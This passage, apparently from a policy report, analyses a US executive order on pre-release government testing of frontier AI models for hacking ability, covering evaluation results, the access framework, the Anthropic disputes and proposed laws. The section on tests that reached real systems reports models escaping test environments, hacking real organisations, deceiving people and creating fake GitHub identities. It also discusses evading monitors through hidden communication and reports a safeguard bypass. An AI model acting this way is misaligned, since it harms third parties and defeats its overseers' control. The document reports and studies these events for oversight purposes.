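The most important limit on this result is a mistake in the set-up, which let the models reach protected internal services from the beginning. AISI says they in effect started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

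The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. The test therefore did not show whether the models could go unnoticed for fifteen hours on a network that people were watching. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software had not been patched since some point before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

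AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. Its safeguards were also off, so members of the public should not expect the same help from the model.

The institute nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the models' performance, and even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The test may therefore underestimate what the models can do, but because of the limits above, it may also overstate the danger to a company with an alert security team.

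Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time it was used. Evaluators can still rank those two models by time and cost, but no longer by success rate. Any government that wants a lasting threshold will face the same problem.

### CAISI's published evaluations

The American assessments on CAISI's 2026 news list all cover Chinese models (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and use American models for comparison. The Commerce Department has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of these reports appeared under the older name.

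The most detailed public results on hacking come from the joint test by CAISI and AISI of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model. The agencies published the results on July 23, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, which had their safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

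On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so a model can take over a weakly defended network without being able to build a full browser exploit. An agency that relied on ExploitBench alone would underrate Kimi K3.

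CAISI also combines different tests into one score, using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use. The method estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together, so it can place models tested on different tasks on the same scale. An extra 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 percent chance would rise to about 91 percent, and a 5 percent chance to about 34 percent. Kimi K3's combined score is less certain than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

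Careful testers can reach different conclusions about how far one model trails another. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On The Last Ones, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 and put the gap between open and closed models at about seven months. Both estimates could be right, because CAISI's combines several kinds of task while AISI's concerns one long attack.

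On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability, as Fasano and colleagues reported. The office is now working on how much a model helps a person who is already attempting a task, which specialists call uplift. Its range tests do not measure this, and a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still save a skilled attacker weeks of work. NIST is taking comments on draft practices for measuring uplift until February 22, 2027.

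### The classified benchmark

The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmark. Maintaining it is important because models have quickly overtaken public tests. The text on the White House website lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order does not define the threshold or name the tasks. It also does not say how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it may use, or whether testers turn off its safeguards. If the aim is to warn of what a model could do in the wrong hands, testers should turn the safeguards off, because a thief could remove them. But a public model with strong safeguards poses a different danger from the same model without them, and a single label cannot record both dangers.

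A developer can withhold an unreleased model from the government's testers, but once the model is public, the agencies can test it without the developer's consent. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers could not opt out of this assessment and might never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". He is right about the label, but sharing a covered model with the government remains voluntary under the order.

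Keeping the tasks secret should stop them from losing their usefulness as fast as ExploitBench did. Some tasks may also use unpatched flaws, or methods that American spies have seen other states use, and publishing those would help attackers. But secrecy does not keep a test useful indefinitely. The models solved Zero Energy even though it was new to them, so the agencies will have to keep writing harder tasks.

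Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether ten attempts were enough, or whether the testers treated two companies' models alike. If the agencies moved the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the next model to pass it was more dangerous or the standard had become stricter. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* calls the benchmark a "classified yardstick" and argues that its secrecy could undermine public trust in the United States and abroad.

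OpenAI's public rules rate a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Because OpenAI published this wording, AISI could compare its Zero Energy results with the second condition and conclude that they supported the company's rating. The terms "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, but outsiders can at least argue about whether a model meets the definition. The American agencies could publish an equally detailed description without revealing any test tasks.

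### Tests that reached real systems

Measuring a model's hacking ability can cause harm. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers guessed that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer, and the companies' monitoring was too weak to rule this out.

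Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that its models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

On August 4, AISI revealed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during one of its cyber evaluations and had tried to deceive real people, according to RANE's *Cyber AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). A government agency that tests a strong model with its safeguards off therefore needs to contain it as carefully as a developer would. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test. This makes a test safer but less realistic, because an attacker's model could normally look things up and download tools.

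In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued joint guidance on test environments. They advised companies to put technical limits on what a model can reach, monitor it with outside tools, and check for hidden communication or other traces that would let it continue unauthorised work. They also asked for rules on when to shut down a test, and for executives to learn the risks before deciding whether to restart it.

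The agencies warned against relying only on other AI systems to watch the model. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress the same month that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this work because their tests produced too much data for people to read. The guidance also recommends independent auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company can decline to let them in.

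## How developers give the government access before release

Federal agencies can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Section 3(b) of the order describes in three short clauses how a developer can give them access, and leaves the details to a separate framework. The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, so the public knows the details only from leaks and companies' accounts of their own releases.

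### From first contact to general release

According to the order's text on the White House website, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides, using the classified threshold. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also jointly choose trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order does not mention general release, which the developer can schedule as it likes.

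Nothing in these clauses lets officials delay a release, but they omit much that a developer would want to know, including how long the NSA director may take to decide. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. She wants a rule that the developer may then release the model unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it. Developers formally have that freedom already, but a written rule would help a company that did not want to risk officials disagreeing.

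The NSA director can hardly decide whether a model is covered without testing it, but the order's 30-day limit and list of protections apply only to models that are already covered. Read strictly, the order doesn't limit how long the director can take to decide or protect the model during that time. The framework may address this.

### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the window as up to 30 days before public release. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define "other trusted partners", but the word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence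 think tank RUSI, likewise interprets the window as an exclusive preview for the US government.

The public could wait months longer if the 30 days end when the developer's partners get the model, rather than at public release. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then gives its partners 60 days to repair their systems, the public would get the model on day 91. If the 30 days ended at public release, the partners would have to do their work in the same month as the government's testers. The order sets no length for the partners' head start, so the total wait under a "30-day review" can be much longer than 30 days, though the developer decides how much longer.

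The framework may count the days differently. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, but a nearly finished model can still go to partners first, so the report does not settle how the days are counted.

### Three forms of access

The order does not specify how a developer should provide access. The simplest way is a remote interface, where the model runs on the developer's computers and the testers send it tasks over a network. This is quick to set up and good enough for most hacking tests, and the model's files never leave the company. But the developer can normally see what the testers send, which is a problem if the tasks are classified. The company could promise not to keep records, but the NSA would have to trust it. The public version's safeguards can also hide what the model can do.

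Developers can supply a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can measure the model's ability, then repeat the tests on the ordinary version to find out how much the safeguards help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises selected agencies early access to both its models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. The main danger is that anyone who steals a tester's login gets abilities that are blocked in the public version. Testers can also cause harm by accident. The unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August happened in a test with internet access on and important safeguards off. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that there were 19, including the creation of fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub.

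The most complete form of access is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. With the weights, an agency can run the model on an isolated classified network where the developer cannot see the tasks. Testers can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it to remove its refusals, as a thief might. Sharing the weights is risky because a company cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen login. A thief could run the model indefinitely without the company's filters or monitoring. This option is also slow, because the agency would need many specialised chips and probably the developer's help.

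A compromise would be to run the model in a secure data centre where the developer cannot see the tasks and the testers cannot copy the weights. According to Axios, the framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses each model. Those measures would fit either this arrangement or a full transfer of the weights.

### What the government promises to protect

The order makes the government's access subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements. Confidentiality rules limit who learns what the developer has shared, such as a launch date or an unfixed weakness. Nondisclosure rules stop those people from passing the information on, and might also stop the developer from revealing what it learns about the classified tests. Cybersecurity rules protect the model from outsiders, and insider-risk rules cover people who already have permission to use it, such as a contractor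 who copies a file. Intellectual-property terms would normally leave ownership with the developer and stop officials from giving its methods to a competitor.

Limits on how an agency uses the model may be the hardest to agree on. An agency that receives a model for testing could also use it to look for ways into foreign networks, which is part of the NSA's job. The order does not forbid this and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that wants firm limits needs a separate agreement, as some developers already had with CAISI.

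### What fits into 30 days

The calendar below is illustrative and does not come from the framework. It assumes that the NSA director has already decided the model is covered, and that the terms of use let agencies search real systems with it.

| Days | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Connects to the model, checks its test tools and restricts staff access | Supplies versions with and without safeguards |
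| 4–10 | Measures hacking ability with safeguards off | Helps with technical problems |
| 8–14 | Tries to get past the safeguards and reports what works | Starts on repairs |
| 11–28 | Searches a few important systems for flaws | Helps confirm the findings |
| 15–25 | Tests the repaired safeguards | Continues repairs |
| 26–30 | Agrees on partners | Prepares the partners' accounts |
| 31 | | Releases the model to partners |

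The hacking tests fit easily into the period before release if the testers have enough computing power to do several runs at once. At the speeds AISI recorded on its Zero Energy range, 12 consecutive runs would take nearly eight days for GPT-6.2 Astra and about three weeks for the slower GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, so it must have done some runs at the same time.

Developers probably have time for one round of repairs to the safeguards before release. In June, Anthropic had to block a method of getting past the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. The government restricted the model on June 12 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. In those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases, and CAISI tested the filter. Anthropic was focusing much of its attention on one narrow method. If a review found several serious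 weaknesses, the developer could easily run out of time to fix them.

Thirty days is too short to patch most of the flaws the model finds. If the agencies report a flaw on day 14, the customary 90 days of secrecy last until day 104, more than ten weeks after the partners get the model. In late May, most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. The government's early access is therefore mainly useful for measuring the model and improving its safeguards. Most patches would have to come during the partners' head start or later.

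### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials presented the framework to selected companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms also attended, according to Forlini, but one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited had to rely on press reports. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

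People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. Developers of open-weight models may welcome one less step before release, but some told Nolan that customers might start to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry U.S. officials most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. Officials said they were considering adding open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

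The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan thought it meant the developer's own staff, which would be a significant restriction because companies often use new models internally for some time before release. If it means government employees, the limit is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

Officials prefer to test nearly finished models. These tests are more relevant to what customers will get, but they come late, when the company may already have used the model for months and has little time left to change it. Testing earlier versions would give the government more warning, though the results might be out of date by the launch.

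### Which models have gone through it

The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed under the framework. The best-documented cases came before the framework was finished. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government and AISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch on June 9. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

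OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 came closer to the order's full sequence. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* confirms that the company showed officials what the models could do and, at their request, first released them to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. General release followed 13 days later, on July 9. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users and defenders, but it accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on the framework. Officials asked for the limits even though OpenAI rated the model below its "Critical" level for hacking.

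GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, may have been the first major test of the finished framework. OpenAI had delayed the model for more safety testing and gave it first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying customers were to get it within days. This resembles the order's sequence, but a staged release alone doesn't show that Astra went through the framework. OpenAI's own policy could explain it equally well, because Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical".

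On June 30, before the framework was finished, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also promised a significant amount of computing power for government testing. Its standard for early access is public, unlike the classified threshold, but Anthropic decides when a model meets it.

### Trusted partners

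Restricted release began in industry with Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April. In June, the company also limited the release of Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

Partners mostly use these models through the developer's ordinary services, so they do not need a copy of the weights. OpenAI provided GPT-5.6 through its API and its coding tool, Codex. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Defenders need these versions because a filter that stops attackers from finding a flaw can also stop engineers from fixing it.

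The government's role in choosing partners grew quickly. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with officials, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, about 20 companies in all. For Mythos 5, the Commerce Department attached a list of permitted organisations to a letter. Under the order, the government and the developer choose partners together, but it sets no criteria. Officials did worry, however, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners.

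De Mooy wrote in August that "roughly 100 organizations" had access, without giving a source. The figure seems to come from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which reported on June 26 that the Commerce Department would let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* attributed the number to Semafor and noted that Anthropic had not given one. The department did not specify one either, according to GovCon Wire. So the figure describes access to one company's model under export controls, five weeks before the framework was finished, rather than the number of trusted partners under the order.

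A place on the list is valuable because partners can fix their systems before their competitors do and learn to use the best model early. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warns that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee access before an election and leave out the other. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or a public list of partners, outsiders would have trouble noticing less blatant favouritism.

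### A proposal for outside assessors

In October Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow, proposed two remedies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). One is for federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to test models against the classified benchmark. A developer would give its model directly to a centre, which would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision. Liu based the proposal on the government's approval process for cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service but an agency decides whether to accept the risk.

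The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. Liu prefers the research centres to CAISI because the centres already have secure facilities and CAISI may have too few staff to finish reviews in 30 days.

These centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for their work. Their reports would also be classified, so the public still could not check them. The proposal's main benefit is that the NSA director would have to decide with someone else's written findings on file. That would make it easier for a cleared reviewer to spot a careless or biased decision.

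The other remedy, which is cheaper and more convincing, is for NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. An applicant would have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. Its commercial gain would have to be proportionate to the public benefit, and being the developer's customer would not be enough. Liu puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for upkeep. Liu cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership formed in 2021 without clear membership rules. CISA's own advisers later urged it to clarify those rules. Published criteria would let a regional power company see whether it qualified, and they would help attackers very little.

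### Reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This does not explain the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling".

There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of it private. A precise definition of a covered model could help a developer keep its model just below the threshold. A list of partners would show hackers which companies hold the most powerful tools, and details of how the government stores models would help someone steal them. These arguments don't apply to the rules on when the 30 days start, how a developer can object to a decision or how a hospital can apply for access. De Mooy points out that the government has long published technical limits in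 export-control rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

The secrecy has also affected civilian testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models in July and September.

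## What holds developers to a voluntary programme

Executive Order 14409 does not oblige developers to take part. Section 3 sets up the benchmark and the early-access framework, but section 3(c), in the Federal Register text, rules out reading section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers developing and publishing a model as well as releasing it, so officials cannot cite section 3 to demand approval for a training run.

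The protection is narrow because section 3(c) governs only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to agencies. The Commerce Department can still impose export controls, and the Pentagon can still refuse to buy from a company. Congress could pass a licensing law, or Trump could amend his own order. Because the order creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, a developer could not sue an agency simply for ignoring section 3(c) and would have to show that the agency had broken some other law.

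### Reasons to take part

A developer that stays out of the programme may still have its model labelled "covered", since the NSA can test any model once it is public. If the developer asks before launch, it can find out whether the model is covered while it still has time to strengthen safeguards and choose partners. The order attaches no duties to the label, but customers might treat it as a warning.

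Developers also get expert help. CAISI's agreements with them provide testing in classified environments, evaluators from across the government, and feedback that companies can use to improve their products (NIST, 2026). People who know what hostile states are doing are harder for a company to hire than good hackers. Good results are also useful publicity. When Anthropic announced on June 30 that Fable 5 would return the next day, it wrote that CAISI's researchers considered the model's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

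Companies that cooperate can influence the rules, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did by commenting on the draft framework. They may also hope to sell more to the government. The order does not make testing a condition of federal contracts, although the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed this in May. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested limiting contracts to developers whose models had completed an evaluation and received a "greenlight". Private buyers could create a similar incentive. A commentator in CPO Magazine noted that NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework gained force when customers, auditors and insurers began to expect it.

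Cooperation may also help the industry avoid a stricter law. This probably matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers that have asked for legislation. The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposed law would write the main state AI laws into federal law, stop states from adding their own, and make CAISI the government's main testing body. Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Both companies already do much of what such a law would require, so complying would cost them less than it would cost competitors that do not.

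### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also pressure developers by means outside the framework, and in 2026 it used two of them on Anthropic. The earlier case began before the order and concerned how the military could use the company's Claude models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

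In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national security needs.

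Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, most of which its lawyers no longer defended. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

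The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, ruling 2–1 on September 25 that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

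This dispute was about contract terms rather than testing. But any developer thinking of refusing a government request now knows that refusing on one subject can mean losing defence business, and that a court may take six months to decide whether the punishment was legal.

### The June shutdown

The second case is more relevant to the programme because it concerned the release of a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, the government sent it a letter invoking export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.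 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, because they could get much the same help elsewhere. But this account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own evidence.

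On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The same day, Anthropic made its promises of early access and computing power, and also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and join the clearinghouse. Despite the timing, nobody has shown that these promises were a condition of getting the models back, and Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. It also had other reasons to settle the dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

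Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, the government asked first and compelled the company only after it declined. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request from officials, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Anthropic shutdown was still in force, which can only have made the request harder to refuse.

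Section 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because the Commerce Department was using a different law. So taking part in the framework is voluntary, but a developer can release a model only as long as no agency with other powers objects. There is no public case of the government punishing a company for staying out of the framework, and the company that faced the harshest measures was already in a dispute with the administration.

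The shutdown also weakens the case for cooperating. Anthropic worked with the US government and Britain's AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the US government restricted the model three days after release. The order has no safe harbour, which would protect developers that complete the review from such restrictions unless new evidence appears. Adding one would give companies a better reason to take part than anything now in the order.

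### Developers outside the arrangement

Smaller laboratories that the White House did not brief in August have little idea what the framework would require of them. Nolan reported that developers of open-weight models are unsure whether they could take part. The order does not exclude foreign companies, but a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

The exclusion of open-weight models matters most because nobody can undo their release. Anthropic could obey the June letter quickly because customers reached Fable 5 through services it could switch off. Downloaded weights run on the user's own computers, so they are as hard to recall as stolen ones. The developer can take down the official download page, but people may already have copied the files to other websites and private drives.

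Developers also cannot force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Most users of ordinary software want a patch because the flaw endangers them, but an attacker with a copy of a dangerous model has good reason to keep the old version. Checking a model before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet the framework covers only closed models.

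The exclusion is defensible because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders time to use the closed models first. A review would also slow American developers while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish their models. But the lead only helps if people patch the flaws before open-weight models catch up, and maintainers of open-source software were already struggling to keep up in May.

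### Senator Warner's alternative

On June 3, the day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told Bessent at a hearing that having "only a voluntary regime" would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a mandatory scheme in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

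Under the bill, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The access would include the weights and any other files and software needed to run the model, so the agency could test it without the developer watching. The developer would also have to enter the model in a new NIST registry, though it could contest whether it needs to.

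The bill would create a board within NIST to work out how to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to count. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, and would also include outside experts, some from AI companies. They would have security clearances and disclose their financial interests. Under the order, the NSA director decides and only has to consult other officials. The bill's definition is also wider than the order's. It covers threats to public health and the economy as well as hacking, and it includes any model that someone "could" modify to become dangerous.

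If NIST found that a developer had released a model without giving the NSA access, it would tell the attorney general, who would give the developer seven days to withdraw the model from the market and provide that access. Otherwise the developer would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without security guidance from the NSA. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which is not much for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. A court could impose a larger fine, but withdrawing the model would probably hurt a large developer more than the minimum would.

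The enforcement rules have two weaknesses. A developer that hands over its model late but keeps selling it could continue to accrue fines until the NSA issues its guidance, for which the bill sets no deadline. The rules also suit closed models much better than open ones. The bill does not exempt open-weight models, but their developers could not withdraw them within seven days, or at all. They could also argue that they no longer "controlled" the copies, the word the bill uses in setting the fine.

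The bill would also create a secure test-bed at the NSA. Infrastructure operators and the companies that write their software could use it to see what a new model could do to their systems before its public release. Private users would pay a subsidised price. A power company could apply for access instead of waiting for a developer and the government to pick it as a trusted partner. A small water utility would still need someone to run the tests.

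Although the bill would place binding requirements on developers, they would not need a licence to release a model. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, but the developer could ignore it and release the model after 21 days, whatever the tests had found.

### Other proposals in Congress

Some later proposals go further. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control, whereas Warner's bill would send every frontier model to the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, told Nolan that the work should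 not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a law, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. That month, she and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee, also wrote to Clayton and Kratsios, urging them to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. The letter isn't binding, but it shows there is some Republican support for the White House doing more.

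### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies on developers' cooperation, as the United States does, because its government set up AISI without any legal power to demand a model. AISI's agreements with developers allowed it to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can see what the cooperation produces.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to this category. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce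 them a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Arrangement | Must a developer give access before release? | Can officials stop or withdraw a model? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Only under other laws | Reportedly excluded |
| Warner's bill | Yes, 21 days, with weights | No new power to block a release | Included |
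| Britain | No | AISI cannot | AISI tests some of them |
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | Yes | Included if they pose systemic risk |

The European threshold is public, so a company can work out in advance whether it applies. But it measures the computation used to train a model, and an efficient model could fall below it and still be good at hacking. The American benchmark measures hacking ability directly, but developers cannot see what the threshold is.

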